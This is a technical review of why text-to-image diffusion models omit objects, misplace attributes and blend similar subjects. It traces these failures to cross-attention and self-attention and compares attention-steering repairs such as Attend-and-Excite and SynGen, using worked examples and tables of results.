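Suppose a region that should become part of the car scores "red" at 2.0 and "green" at 1.5, ignoring the other tokens. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

weight of "red" = e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^1.5) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 4.48) ≈ 0.62

"Green", the wrong colour for this region, gets the remaining 0.38. The region receives 0.62 times the value vector of "red" plus 0.38 times that of "green". Other heads, layers and steps also contribute, so the region won't necessarily turn brown.

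Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 12.0 and 11.5 would give the same weights. A gap of 2 leaves the weaker word 12% of the weight, and a gap of 5 leaves it less than 1%. *Training-Free Consistent Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) relies on this property and describes the exponential in softmax as a gate that keeps unrelated subjects from leaking into one another. The gate works poorly when the scores are close.

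The same sums show how an object can lose every region. In this invented example, the image has four regions and the prompt has two objects.

| Region | Score of "car" | Score of "bench" | Weight of "car" | Weight of "bench" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.62 | 0.38 |

"Bench" has a positive score in all four regions, but "car" scores higher in each. Softmax fixes the total of each row but not of each column, so "bench" may not get a high weight in any region. If its score in region 4 rose from 1.0 to 2.0, its weight there would be 0.62 to the car's 0.38, and a bench might appear. Small differences in score, such as those between two seeds, could therefore determine whether an object appears in the image.

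Real prompts have more tokens, including a start marker to which Stable Diffusion consistently gives a high weight, as Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues (2023) note in *Attend-and-Excite*. If the marker scored 5.0 in region 1, it would take 87% of the weight and leave 12% for "car" and 2% for "bench". Chefer and colleagues drop the marker and apply softmax again to the remaining tokens before they read the maps. The resulting maps show how the words rank against one another in a region, but not how much the region receives from them in total.

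In a multimodal diffusion transformer, words also compete with image regions for attention, because both are in the same softmax. If all 4,096 image tokens and 333 text tokens of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium had equal scores, the text would get only 7.5% of the attention weight.

### Objects without a strong region

Chefer and colleagues propose that an object appears only if its token dominates at least one region, reaching a certain weight there in the early steps. Even then, the model may draw only part of the object, such as a silhouette that resembles an animal's body.

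On this view, similar objects should be especially likely to compete for the same regions. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, tested this on Stable Diffusion 2.0 with 1,000 prompts. About half paired nouns from the same category, such as "a giraffe and a zebra", and the rest paired nouns from different categories, such as "a cake and a bus". Three people looked at each picture and marked which objects they saw. Both objects appeared in 52% of pictures when the nouns shared a category and in 61% when they didn't.

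Tang and colleagues made one map per word by enlarging the attention maps to the size of the picture and adding them up over all heads, layers and steps. They kept the regions with at least 40% of the map's highest value, then measured the overlap between two words as the area their regions shared divided by the total area they covered. The overlap averaged 46.7% for pairs of nouns from the same category and 22.9% for other pairs. Pairs with an overlap of 40% or less were generated correctly 72% to 78% of the time, compared with 10% to 36% for pairs with an overlap of 60% or more.

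The overlap could be a result of the neglect rather than its cause, so this evidence for the competition account may be weaker than it looks. If the picture contains only a giraffe, the zebra's map has no zebra to cover and may end up on the giraffe.

A token has an attention map whether or not its object appears in the image, so we can't tell from the map of a finished image whether weak attention caused an omission. Chefer and colleagues raise this problem themselves, calling the maps of omitted objects "misleading and inaccurate" as explanations. When Stable Diffusion draws the cat but leaves out the frog, the map of "cat" covers the cat, but the map of "frog" highlights regions unrelated to a frog. The accuracy check by Tang and colleagues doesn't solve this problem, because the hand-drawn outlines, which their maps overlapped by about 60%, covered only objects that were present.

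Chefer and colleagues' repair adjusts the latent during generation to raise the highest attention weight of the most neglected object. The frog then appears, and both attention maps cover the right animals. This shows that maps can be accurate once the objects exist and that an intervention aimed at attention can restore a missing object. Weak attention may not have caused the omission, though, because changing the latent also changes the denoiser's other computations.

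Maps from early steps, while the layout can still change, are better evidence than those from the finished picture. But when Betti and colleagues train a network to predict missing objects partway through generation, they give it the object's text embedding and a forecast of the final picture as well as the map.

Polaczek and colleagues intervene more directly by adding a bias to the attention scores before softmax. They tested this on LTX-2, which generates video and sound together, with a prompt in which a parrot on a pirate's shoulder speaks. Without the bias, the pirate looked partly like a parrot and spoke instead of the bird. Biasing the attention between text and both video and sound restored his appearance, but he still spoke. Biasing the attention between sound and video made the parrot speak but left the pirate's appearance wrong. Applying both biases corrected both errors. They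 could also use the same kind of bias to cause leakage deliberately. These results link particular attention layers to particular errors much better than an attention map can, although a model that also generates sound has a source of confusion that ordinary image models lack.

### Attributes over the wrong object

A word can influence the wrong object, as with the bear with a beak-like mouth, where the map of "bird" covered the mouth. This is common for adjectives. In pictures that Tang and colleagues made from 1,000 ordinary captions, an average of 38% of an adjective's map lay outside the map of the noun it described.

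They then held all the attention maps fixed and changed only the adjective in "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed". With "wooden", the shed turned wooden too. With "metallic", it turned grey. One explanation is that the adjective's broad map delivered the new material to the background. But "shed" comes after the adjective in the prompt, so its embedding may already contain "wooden". Fixing the maps doesn't exclude that route. (As Tang and colleagues point out, some of this spread may also be sensible, since rusty shovels often belong in rusty places.)

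A newer experiment avoids the problem of missing objects because the model receives a finished image that contains both of them. Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, used Stable Diffusion 2 as a classifier. The program adds noise ε to the latent of an image and asks the denoiser to estimate that noise under each candidate prompt c. The prompt with the smallest average error wins:

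error(c) = average over t of wₜ·‖ε − estimate(zₜ, t, c)‖²

Here zₜ is the noisy latent at step t and wₜ is the weight of that step. For attributes, they used only the noisiest fifth of the schedule.

One image contained an orange carrot and a purple eggplant. With the prompt "an orange carrot and another object", the attention map for "carrot" covered the carrot, but with "a purple carrot and another object", it moved to the eggplant. The requested colour had evidently shifted the noun's map away from the object it names. Fathi and colleagues report the same effect for images with unnatural colours, and conclude that it is built into cross-attention.

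The text encoder could also explain why a noun's attention map follows a colour. In "a purple carrot", the embedding of "carrot" can include information from "purple", as it should if the model is to bind the two. A key made from that mixed embedding would match purple regions as well as carrots, even if cross-attention were matching correctly.

Fathi and colleagues also measured how often, as a percentage, the classifier chose the right attribute for an object and how often it chose the attribute of the other object in the image.

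| Attribute | Right, object alone | Right, two objects | Other object's attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural colours | 77.6 | 21.2 | 64.0 |
| Unnatural colours | 100.0 | 61.5 | 33.9 |
| Characteristic part | 35.6 | 11.2 | 16.0 |
| Material or texture | 36.6 | 7.9 | 15.6 |
| Shape | 81.2 | 55.4 | 44.6 |
| Size | 62.0 | 53.3 | 46.7 |
| Temperature | 81.0 | 48.7 | 51.3 |

In the last three rows, the two-object figures add up to 100, so the classifier was apparently choosing between two answers and did little better than chance. For parts and materials, it was often wrong even when the object was alone, so those rows are weaker evidence about binding.

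The two colour rows show that misrouted attention can't be the whole reason for the classifier's wrong choices. With natural colours, the classifier chose the other object's colour three times as often as the right one. With unnatural colours, it was right nearly twice as often as it made that mistake. Yet each object's share of attention was almost the same in both cases. Fathi and colleagues attribute the wrong choices to learned associations. "Carrot" already implies orange, so the colour word can be applied to the other object. This result fits Feng and colleagues' yellow kitchen example, where a stray attention map did little harm.

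The study's evidence about routing is limited to colour. For other attributes, it shows where the denoiser's errors fall in the image but not the attention maps. The colour bias was somewhat weaker on Stable Diffusion 3, but Fathi and colleagues report only scores for that model. Their bias measure also ranged from 60.5 to 82.0 out of 100 across twelve wordings of the prompt. They say that the diffusion classifier binds attributes more accurately than a CLIP classifier with the same text encoder in every category beyond colour, but their own figures for material and texture are 7.9% and 25.9%.

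Choosing a prompt for an existing image is also a different task from generating an image. Fathi and colleagues checked one case by having the model redraw an image of a table and a round clock. When the prompt was "a square table and another object", squarish forms appeared on the clock while the table barely changed. Without "square" in the prompt, the clock stayed round. The attribute can therefore leak into the generated image, but a single scene doesn't show how often this happens.

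### Similar objects that blend into each other

Two objects can exchange features even when each word has its own region, because the queries, keys and values in self-attention all come from the image. In *Be Yourself*, Dahary, Patashnik and colleagues (2024) consider this exchange a main cause of failure when a prompt names similar things.

They reason that if a kitten and a puppy look alike, the regions that form them produce similar queries, which lead to similar attention weights. In cross-attention, both animals' regions receive nearly the same mix of "kitten" and "puppy". In self-attention, the kitten's ear gets almost as high a score from a region in the puppy's ear as the rest of the puppy does. If the scores were 2.0 for the puppy and 1.5 for the kitten, the kitten would supply 38% of what the puppy's ear receives.

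To check this, Dahary and colleagues reduced the queries to two dimensions and plotted them. When Stable Diffusion generated the animals separately, the queries for a kitten and a puppy overlapped a little, and those for a hamster and a squirrel were thoroughly mixed. When it generated each pair together, the queries mixed in both cases. The puppy got a kitten's raised ears and triangular nose, and the squirrel got the hamster's pink feet. For a crab and a frog, they traced self-attention from the eyes and legs. Those regions took information from the matching parts of the other animal, and both animals came out with the crab's colour and the frog's toe pads.

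Similarity can also be purely visual. The queries of the kitten and the puppy overlapped at all three resolutions that Dahary and colleagues examined. Those of a lizard and a fruit overlapped only at the highest resolution, where the U-Net determines texture. This fits the image, where the two objects had different shapes but shared a surface texture. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, Su, He and colleagues (2025, *MIFO*) also found that the queries of similar-looking objects were entangled.

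These plots come from a few chosen examples, but *Improving Multi-Subject Consistency in Open-Domain Image Generation with Isolation and Reposition Attention* (2024) measured the average self-attention response that a subject gets from each token of the other subjects and of the background. With two subjects, the averages were 0.117 from the other subject and 0.104 from the background. With three, they were 0.136 and 0.100. Subjects draw more on one another than on the background, but only about 13% more when there are two of them. *Storybooth* (2025) shows a stronger effect when several pictures share self-attention to keep characters consistent. A black and white cat, for example, ends up with a dog's face.

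An experiment that blocks the exchange is more informative. Dahary and colleagues add a mask M to the scores:

weights = softmax(QKᵀ + M)

The mask M is minus infinity wherever one subject would take information from another subject's region or word, and zero elsewhere. Since e to the power of minus infinity is zero, the unwanted weight becomes zero. In a test that removed the mask during the denoising steps but kept the rest of the method, the leakage returned. A requested puppy became a kitten, and a red lizard became a second turtle.

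The user has to supply a box for each subject, and the boxes alone could explain better pictures. On the counting prompts of DrawBench, a set of difficult test prompts, a rival method that uses boxes without this mask had a recall (roughly the share of requested objects that appeared) of 0.78, no better than unmodified Stable Diffusion. The full method of Dahary and colleagues had a recall of 0.88. This suggests that blocking the exchange helps beyond what boxes do, although the methods also differ in other ways. Dahary and colleagues attribute the remaining leakage to imperfect placement and outlines.

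Separating the objects completely doesn't solve the problem either, because self-attention across the image also makes the light, background and object edges fit together. Dahary and colleagues warn that completely separating the features, or pushing the queries apart, can give poor results. A method that pushed the queries apart gave the hamster and the squirrel distinct colours, but also a cartoonish texture, and it left the puppy without a face.

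Blending may also contribute to miscounts. The suitcases in "three suitcases" share one word, so cross-attention can't distinguish them by word, and they also look alike. *Training-Free Layout-to-Image Generation with Marginal Attention Constraints* (2024) reports that neighbouring boxes for objects with the same description often produce the wrong count, and attributes this to interference between their cross-attention scores.

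A repair for one of these problems can expose another. *Obtaining Favorable Layouts for Multiple Object Generation* (2024) observes that Stable Diffusion 2.1 mostly fails by leaving subjects out and seldom by blending them. Chefer and colleagues' repair makes more subjects appear, but they blend, so some ducks have a frog's greenish colour and squat build. Giving each word a strong region evidently doesn't stop similar regions from sharing features. Dahary and colleagues argue that leakage in cross-attention and self-attention reinforce each other, so blocking only one isn't enough.

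Most of this evidence comes from U-Nets. *MultiCrafter* (2025) describes a similar "attention bleeding" in diffusion transformers, where the attention regions of different subjects become entangled and their attributes leak. But its task is to copy subjects from reference pictures, so it doesn't show how often this happens when a model such as FLUX.1 works from a prompt alone.

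## Repairs that steer attention while the image is being made

A U-Net computes its cross-attention maps at every denoising step, so a program can read them while the picture is still mostly noise. If no region attends strongly to "frog" early on, the program can change the latent or the attention weights before the layout is fixed. The model's trained weights don't change. Most repairs of this kind date from 2023 and 2024, and most of their tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4. The scores are outdated, but they still show which failures this kind of steering can repair.

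### Raising the weakest object

Attend-and-Excite, the repair by Chefer and colleagues, is the starting point for most of the others. It puts their condition for an object to appear, a token that dominates at least one region, into a formula. In each of the first 25 of 50 denoising steps, the program does the following:

1. It takes the object tokens, which the user chooses or a part-of-speech tagger finds by looking for nouns.
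2. It runs the U-Net and averages the attention maps of all heads in the layers that divide the image into 16 × 16 regions. It then drops the start marker and applies softmax to the remaining tokens.
3. It smooths each object's map, replacing every value with a weighted average of that value and its eight neighbours.
4. It computes a loss for each object s and keeps the largest one:

   loss(s) = 1 − max(map of s)

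   L = largest loss(s)

5. It works out the gradient ∇L, which gives the direction in which changes to the latent z raise L fastest, and moves the latent the opposite way:

   new z = z − α·∇L

6. It runs the U-Net again on the new latent and takes the ordinary denoising step.

The step size α starts at 20 and falls to 10. L is the largest of the losses, so each update strengthens only the weakest object. A different object may be weakest at the next step.

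One small shift per step is sometimes not enough. At steps 0, 10 and 20, the program repeats the update until every object's highest smoothed value reaches 0.05, 0.5 and 0.8 respectively, or until it has made 20 updates. Chefer and colleagues raise the threshold gradually because many updates at once can push the latent away from those the U-Net was trained on and make the picture incoherent. At step 0 the latent is still the starting noise, so these first updates resemble the repairs that optimise only the noise.

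### One update for "a cat and a frog"

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the program has reached step 10, where the threshold is 0.5. The table shows the nine regions around the highest value in each word's map.

| Row | Cat, left | Cat, middle | Cat, right | Frog, left | Frog, middle | Frog, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Middle | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
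| Bottom | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

With Chefer and colleagues' settings, the smoothing filter gives the middle region a weight of about 0.62, each region beside, above or below it 0.084, and each corner 0.011. The smoothed peaks are

cat: 0.62 × 0.80 + 0.084 × 2.40 + 0.011 × 2.00 ≈ 0.72

frog: 0.62 × 0.40 + 0.084 × 0.40 + 0.011 × 0.20 ≈ 0.28

where 2.40 and 0.40 are the sums of the four side values, and 2.00 and 0.20 are the sums of the corners. The frog loses more to smoothing because its peak is a lone spike. This matters in practice. Without smoothing, "crown" got a very high value on a small patch of a rabbit's head, and the model drew no full crown.

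The losses are 0.28 for the cat and 0.72 for the frog, so L is 0.72 and the gradient depends only on the frog's map. If the gradient for one entry of the latent is 0.01 and α is 16, that entry falls by 0.16. The program updates every other entry in the same way, using that entry's own gradient.

Since the loss of 0.72 is above the limit of 0.5 (1 − 0.5), the program runs the U-Net again on the new latent. Suppose the frog's peak is now 0.41. The loss, 0.59, is still too high, so the program updates the latent again. If the next peak is 0.53, the loss is 0.47 and the loop ends. The program applies the update from this last pass and goes on to the denoising step. The gradient strengthens the region where "frog" already had its highest value, so the procedure doesn't choose where to put the frog.

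### What the repair gains and costs

Chefer and colleagues showed 65 people pictures for 30 prompts, each naming two animals or objects, and asked which of four methods produced the picture that best matched the prompt. Attend-and-Excite received 91% of the votes for pairs of animals and 77% to 78% for the other prompts. These votes are preferences, so they don't show how many pictures were correct. On an A100 graphics card, Attend-and-Excite increased the time per picture from 5.6 seconds to 9.7, or to 15.4 when the program had to repeat updates.

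Steering past step 25 left visible artefacts and changed little in the content. Unlikely combinations, such as an elephant with a sombrero, sometimes came out looking like paintings. The CLIP similarity between the clearer of the two objects and its description also fell by 2% to 3%. Chefer and colleagues expected this, because an object gets less of the picture when it shares it with another.

The loss contains no term for colours, yet colours improved too. Chefer and colleagues attribute this to the text encoder, where the embedding of "cat" in "a blue cat" already carries some information about "blue", so restoring the cat tends to restore its colour. If they are right, the colour should reach the right object more often, but the method should not stop it from also reaching the wrong one. Counts made by people in a later study fit this prediction.

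### Matching attributes to their nouns

That study is by Rassin, Hirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Linguistic Binding in Diffusion Models*, who propose a repair called SynGen. It begins with a grammatical parser, which finds the nouns in the prompt and the words that modify them. For "a red car and a green bench", the pairs are "red" with "car" and "green" with "bench". The program then shifts the latent as Attend-and-Excite does, but with a loss that compares maps:

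L = Σ dist(modifier, its noun) − average of dist(either of them, unrelated words)

The sum includes one average for every pair. To measure the distance between two maps, the program scales each map so that its values add up to one, then averages the Kullback–Leibler divergences in both directions. This divergence is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

In a hypothetical picture, the bench is in the left half and the car is in the right half. The map of "bench" is (0.8, 0.2), that of "car" is (0.2, 0.8), and that of "green" is even at (0.5, 0.5), which puts "green" at a distance of 0.21 from both nouns. If the map of "green" moves to (0.8, 0.2), its distance to "bench" falls to 0 and its distance to "car" rises to 0.83, and both changes lower the loss.

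Both terms are necessary. When Rassin and colleagues removed the first, objects merged, and a crown that should have been white came out a different color. When they removed the second, more objects went missing, perhaps because nothing kept the nouns' attention maps apart.

People checked pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with and without the two repairs. In the table, "right object" is the percentage of attributes that appear on the object they belong to, and "wrong object" is the percentage that appear on an object they don't belong to. An attribute that spreads to both objects counts in both columns.

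| Prompts | Method | Right object | Wrong object | Objects missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pairs | None | 59.1 | 68.6 | 20.6 |
| Simple pairs | Attend-and-Excite | 81.9 | 63.8 | 1.4 |
| Simple pairs | SynGen | 94.8 | 23.8 | 2.8 |
| Many unusual modifiers | None | 47.8 | 30.4 | 26.2 |
| Many unusual modifiers | Attend-and-Excite | 52.5 | 31.6 | 10.8 |
| Many unusual modifiers | SynGen | 74.9 | 19.5 | 16.3 |
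| Natural captions | None | 52.7 | 27.2 | 36.6 |
| Natural captions | Attend-and-Excite | 56.3 | 26.4 | 33.2 |
| Natural captions | SynGen | 63.7 | 14.4 | 34.4 |

On the simple pairs, Attend-and-Excite put far more attributes on the right object but barely reduced the number on the wrong one, as the text-encoder explanation predicts. SynGen reduced the number on the wrong object by almost two thirds. On prompts with many modifiers, SynGen dropped about 50% more objects than Attend-and-Excite, so Rassin and colleagues are generous in describing the two as on par for missing objects. Neither repair did much about missing objects on natural captions. Those captions describe whole scenes, and a loss based on the weakest noun or on pairs of words may not be enough.

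SynGen took 9.8 seconds per picture, compared with 4 for the unmodified model and 8.8 for Attend-and-Excite on the same machine. With updates in all 50 steps, more pictures came out blurred. In the main comparison, raters found SynGen's pictures the most appealing. But when they compared versions of the loss on 100 prompts, they preferred the look of the unmodified model's pictures slightly more often (28 to 22). SynGen's appeal in the main comparison may therefore have come partly from matching the prompt. SynGen also depends on its parser and does nothing for modifiers the parser misses.

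### Masking instead of pulling

SynGen encourages a colour to stay with its noun. Trusca, Nuyts and colleagues (2024), in *Object-Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generation*, enforce this with a mask, which they call Focused Cross-Attention. The program generates the picture once in the ordinary way, averages each object's attention map over all layers and steps, and rescales the average to run from 0 to 1. It then starts again from the same noise, blocking an attribute's attention wherever its object's rescaled value is below a threshold, so "green" can reach only the regions where "bench" was active in the first run. The mask is the same kind that Dahary and colleagues put between subjects.

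Two runs double the computation, but the first can stop after 10% of the steps and keep over 99% of the benefit, by the automatic measure that Trusca and colleagues used. That would cut the extra computation to about a tenth of a full run. The program needs no gradients and doesn't adjust the latent, which may help to preserve image quality. The usual automatic measures of quality hardly changed on 10,000 ordinary captions.

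The mask can't stop a colour that is already in the noun's embedding. If the embedding of "bench" contains some of "red", it adds red wherever "bench" influences the image, even when the word "red" is masked out. Trusca and colleagues therefore combine the mask with new embeddings, called DisCLIP. CLIP encodes the full prompt, each phrase in it, and shortened versions of the prompt in which a phrase is reduced to its main noun. DisCLIP then removes the padding from the results and joins them into one sequence.

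People then judged pictures generated from prompts with two coloured objects. The table gives the percentage of pictures with both objects in the right colours, and the percentage in which an object had at least some of the other's colour. The repair combines the mask with DisCLIP, except for DeepFloyd, which uses T5 and received only the mask.

| Starting method | Both right, before | Both right, after | Colour spread, before | Colour spread, after |
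|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 20.7 | 22.2 | 64.9 | 56.8 |
| DeepFloyd | 35.6 | 43.1 | 73.0 | 60.6 |
| Attend-and-Excite | 46.8 | 60.2 | 65.4 | 64.5 |
| SynGen | 45.3 | 47.2 | 32.1 | 27.4 |

On unmodified Stable Diffusion, the repair reduced the spread of colours but hardly increased the number of correct pictures. Neglect is a likely reason. If the first run produces no region for the bench, the mask has nowhere useful to confine "green". The same repair gained 13 points when added to Attend-and-Excite, which supplies the missing objects. But it barely changed the colour spread there, so the gain can't come mainly from stopping leaks.

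Once SynGen has matched the attention maps to the prompt's grammar, changing the embeddings apparently helps more than restricting attention further. Trusca and colleagues trained a network to tell whether a picture came from the original prompt or one with the attributes swapped. It chose correctly for 80.3% of pictures made with SynGen, 82.3% when the attention mask was added, and 86.5% when DisCLIP's embeddings alone were added. This fits the view that some of the mixing happens in the text encoder, although new embeddings also change the keys and therefore the attention maps.

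### Settling the objects before their colours

A loss that pulls the attention maps for "green" and "bench" together can decrease if the "green" map moves to the bench or if the "bench" map moves to wherever "green" already is. The second may spoil a layout that was correct. In *CoBind*, Chen, Caldwell and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by handling objects and attributes at different times.

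In roughly the first 30% of the steps, the program strengthens each object's map, reduces the overlap between objects, and applies relations such as "to the left of". Between 30% and 70%, it binds attributes. It turns each object's map into a soft region M, with values near 1 inside the object and near 0 outside, and measures the share of the attribute's attention that falls inside:

s(green, bench) = Σ map of "green" × M(bench) / Σ map of "green"

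The binding loss is

L = −log( e^(s(green, bench)/τ) / Σ e^(s(green, object)/τ) )

where the sum runs over all the objects and τ sets how sharply the loss separates them. With τ at 0.2, shares of 0.6 for the bench and 0.3 for the car give a loss of 0.20. If the shares change to 0.8 and 0.1, the loss falls to 0.03. (These values are invented.)

A stop-gradient protects the layout. When the program works out how to change the latent, it treats M as a constant, so the gradient has no term for moving the bench. The bench may still move a little, because both maps come from the same latent and any change to it can affect both. In the last 30% of the steps, the program leaves the latent alone so that the model can finish the details.

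*CoBind* also compares five repairs on Stable Diffusion 1.5. It would be the most recent ranking of these methods, but some or all of its scores may be placeholders, so they can't support one. The introduction says that "exact improvements will be added after the experiments are completed", and the results section describes what the discussion "should report", yet the tables are complete. They give an average on T2I-CompBench++ of 0.325 for the unmodified model, 0.348 for Attend-and-Excite, 0.376 for SynGen and 0.453 for CoBind, which adds 119% to the generation time. *CoBind* also ranks Feng and colleagues' Structured Diffusion above Attend-and-Excite on colour, whereas Rassin and colleagues' raters found the opposite on all three sets of prompts.

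The human comparisons from 2023 and 2024 are therefore the better evidence, even though they are old. They suggest using Attend-and-Excite when objects are missing and SynGen when colours spread to the wrong objects. CoBind's division into stages is a reasonable proposal, but its testing is incomplete.

### Strengthening chosen attention heads

The methods so far average over attention heads or treat them alike. Park, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*, ask whether particular heads handle particular kinds of content. They chose 34 concepts, such as colours, animals and materials, with ten example words for each. While Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has 128 cross-attention heads, generated 2,100 pictures, they checked at every step which concept's word drew the most attention in each head, and gave that concept a point for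 the head. A concept's points across the 128 heads, scaled to average 1, form its head relevance vector.

To test the vectors, they multiplied a word's maps by −2 in one head after another. The copper in a picture disappeared after 11 heads when they started with those most relevant to materials, but only after 71 when they started with the least relevant, so the heads do seem to specialise. To strengthen a concept, the program multiplies a word's map in each head by that head's entry in the vector. An entry of 3 triples the word's weights in that head, and an entry of 0.2 cuts them to a fifth.

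Rescaling probably can't restore a missing object by itself. Chefer and colleagues tested a simpler version, which multiplies an object's whole map, and it often left the object out. They explain that a larger multiplier strengthens a word only where its map is already active, and a neglected object has no region of its own. Park and colleagues therefore tested their vectors on neglect by adding them to Attend-and-Excite. For prompts with two animals, the CLIP similarity of the weaker animal rose from 0.161 to 0.202 with Attend-and-Excite and to 0.208 with both. Across all their measures and prompts, the vectors raised scores by a further 2.3% to 6.3%. Most of the improvement came from Attend-and-Excite, and the scores don't show how many more animals appeared.

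The vectors helped much more when the model had drawn the wrong meaning of a word. In ten ambiguous cases, including "lavender" as a colour and "Apple" as a brand, human raters found that misreadings fell from 63.0% to 15.9%. In these cases the word already has a place in the picture, and the program only has to change what the word contributes there. Park and colleagues confirmed that heads specialise in SDXL but did not report repairing neglect in that model.

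### Using attention to rewrite the prompt

Attention can also guide a repair that changes the prompt instead of the latent. In *Repairing Catastrophic-Neglect in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Attention-Guided Feature Enhancement*, Chang, Li and colleagues (2024) noticed that Stable Diffusion could draw a missing donut when the prompt included "hollow-centered", and a missing bird when the prompt used the word "eagle". Their program, Patcher, generates a picture and uses CLIP to find missing objects. A language model suggests shapes and colours for these objects, and a dictionary of word relations supplies more specific nouns. Patcher then tries the new prompts, using the difference in total attention between the missing and present objects to guide its search.

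In an earlier trial with hand-written changes, the attention gap narrowed in 81% of the pictures that became correct and 29% of those that stayed wrong. The gap is therefore a useful guide, but, like the overlap between maps, it may be a result of whether the object appears rather than the cause.

Three people judged whether each final picture matched its prompt. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the percentages were as follows.

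| Prompts | Unmodified | Attend-and-Excite | Patcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pairs | 72.4 | 85.4 | 96.0 |
| Two objects in a fuller sentence | 49.6 | 69.4 | 80.2 |
| Three objects | 14.0 | 34.3 | 48.2 |

The comparison favours Patcher because it can try again, and it needed 2.3 attempts on average for a successful repair. An unmodified model that succeeds half the time would reach 75% with two independent attempts and a perfect judge to pick the better picture. Retrying doesn't fully explain Patcher's result, though, because a control method that let a language model rewrite the prompt freely, with up to eight attempts, reached only 69.1% on the two-object sentences. The scores also don't reflect a drawback of Patcher's repairs, which is that a user who asked for a bird may not want an eagle. Patcher doesn't repair attributes.

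### Why these methods don't count

None of these losses or masks encodes how many objects the prompt asks for. In "three suitcases", the word "suitcases" has a single attention map. If the map's highest smoothed value is 0.9, Attend-and-Excite's loss is 0.1, whether the map has one such peak, three or five. The update may produce a suitcase in an image that would otherwise have none, but the loss doesn't push the model to add more suitcases or remove extra ones to reach three.

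SynGen's loss has the same gap. If the prompt is "three red suitcases" and the model draws five red ones, the maps of "red" and "suitcases" can match perfectly. Rassin and colleagues found that SynGen, like the methods they compared it with, drew more objects than requested as prompts gained modifiers. Focused Cross-Attention would keep "red" on all five suitcases. *CoBind* averages the highest values in an object's map instead of taking only the peak, but those values can all lie on one suitcase or spread over several.

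Chen, Caldwell and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't assign each object its own region, and they expect only a small improvement in counting. They also expect trouble with "a red dog and a blue dog", because the attention maps for the two occurrences of "dog" may merge early on, leaving no separate region for each colour. To count objects, a loss would need the number of separate regions a word should have and the boundaries between them, but a single word's attention map supplies neither.

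These methods also rely on the separate cross-attention layers of a U-Net. FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 don't have those layers, so the same losses can't be applied to them directly. For those models, *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* instead steers a signal inside the denoiser that a concept is being omitted.

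## The view that the image generator's internal features lose or override the prompt

In FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, joint attention keeps updating the prompt's vectors inside the denoiser, and some researchers think the errors arise there. The denoiser might lose part of the prompt during these updates. Or the prompt information might survive but be overridden by a stronger association from training, as when the model generates a red stop sign although the prompt asks for a white one.

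### Why the text vectors can drift

A diffusion transformer's training loss depends only on its output for the image tokens. *Prompt Reinjection* (2026) argues that this allows the text tokens' representations to drift. Training influences how the denoiser changes its representation of "bench" only through the effect on the image, so nothing directly requires the later blocks to preserve the word's meaning.

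The researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, on the text vectors at each layer of Stable Diffusion 3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev. Each probe classified tokens as nouns, adjectives, spatial relations, numbers or something else. Accuracy fell with depth in all three models, most sharply for spatial relations. For each token, the researchers also listed the k tokens with the most similar vectors at the input and again at later layers. The overlap between the input list and the later lists shrank steadily with depth.

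The falling accuracy doesn't establish that the denoiser forgets which colour belongs to which object, because word type is a crude test of meaning. The vector for "green" could stop being recognisable as an adjective and still make the bench green, or it could stay recognisable as an adjective after losing its link to a noun.

A second experiment changed the vectors. While the model generated a picture for prompt A, the researchers added text vectors from prompt B, which differed in one attribute:

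text vector of A ← text vector of A + w·(early text vector of B)

Adding the first block's input vectors for prompt B in later blocks, with w between 0.01 and 0.1, shifted the pictures toward prompt B, for example in the material or the number of objects. Later blocks evidently still respond to information in the form it has at the input.

*Prompt Reinjection* adds the prompt's own early vectors back into later layers. Since vectors at different depths differ in scale and orientation, the program first normalises both sets and rotates the early one to match the later one. After adding them, it restores the later layer's original average and spread. This raised the overall GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 by 6.48% and that of FLUX.1-dev by 5.64%. The gains are consistent with the denoiser losing prompt information, but anything that strengthens the prompt's influence might have a similar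 effect, as classifier-free guidance does.

### Where the meaning goes

The text vectors could also lose information harmlessly, because the image has already absorbed it. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of this in models that use a language model as text encoder. These encoders receive the prompt inside a chat template, a fixed text containing instructions and markers for the beginning and end of the user's message. Some or all of the template's tokens then enter the denoiser along with the prompt.

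These template tokens receive most of the attention that image regions give to text. In the full-sized FLUX.2, which has 32 billion parameters and uses a Mistral language model as its encoder, they received 92% of it on GenEval's prompts. They received more attention than the whole prompt in 99.8% of the combinations of step, layer and head. This is partly because there are 33 template tokens and only about eight prompt tokens, but template tokens also received 3.3 times as much attention per token. In Qwen-Image, which keeps only five template tokens, their share was 76% on the same prompts and 29% on much longer ones.

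Li and colleagues tested whether the attention heads that attend to the prompt also determine the picture. They ran a fast version of Qwen-Image for a single step, once with "An apple" and once with "A banana", then copied the queries, keys and values of chosen heads from the banana run into the apple run. When they started with the heads that attended most to the prompt words, the picture drifted toward a portrait of a person rather than a banana. The model also draws such a portrait when the prompt is empty. When they started with the heads that attended least to the prompt, copying about 18% of the 1,440 heads was enough to produce a banana.

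Li and colleagues next blocked the template tokens from attending to the prompt, and the apple remained. When they instead blocked those tokens from attending to the image, the apple disappeared once the blocking covered the first two layers. They conclude that the prompt's meaning enters the image in the first layer, that the template tokens collect it from the image in the second, and that later layers read it from those tokens.

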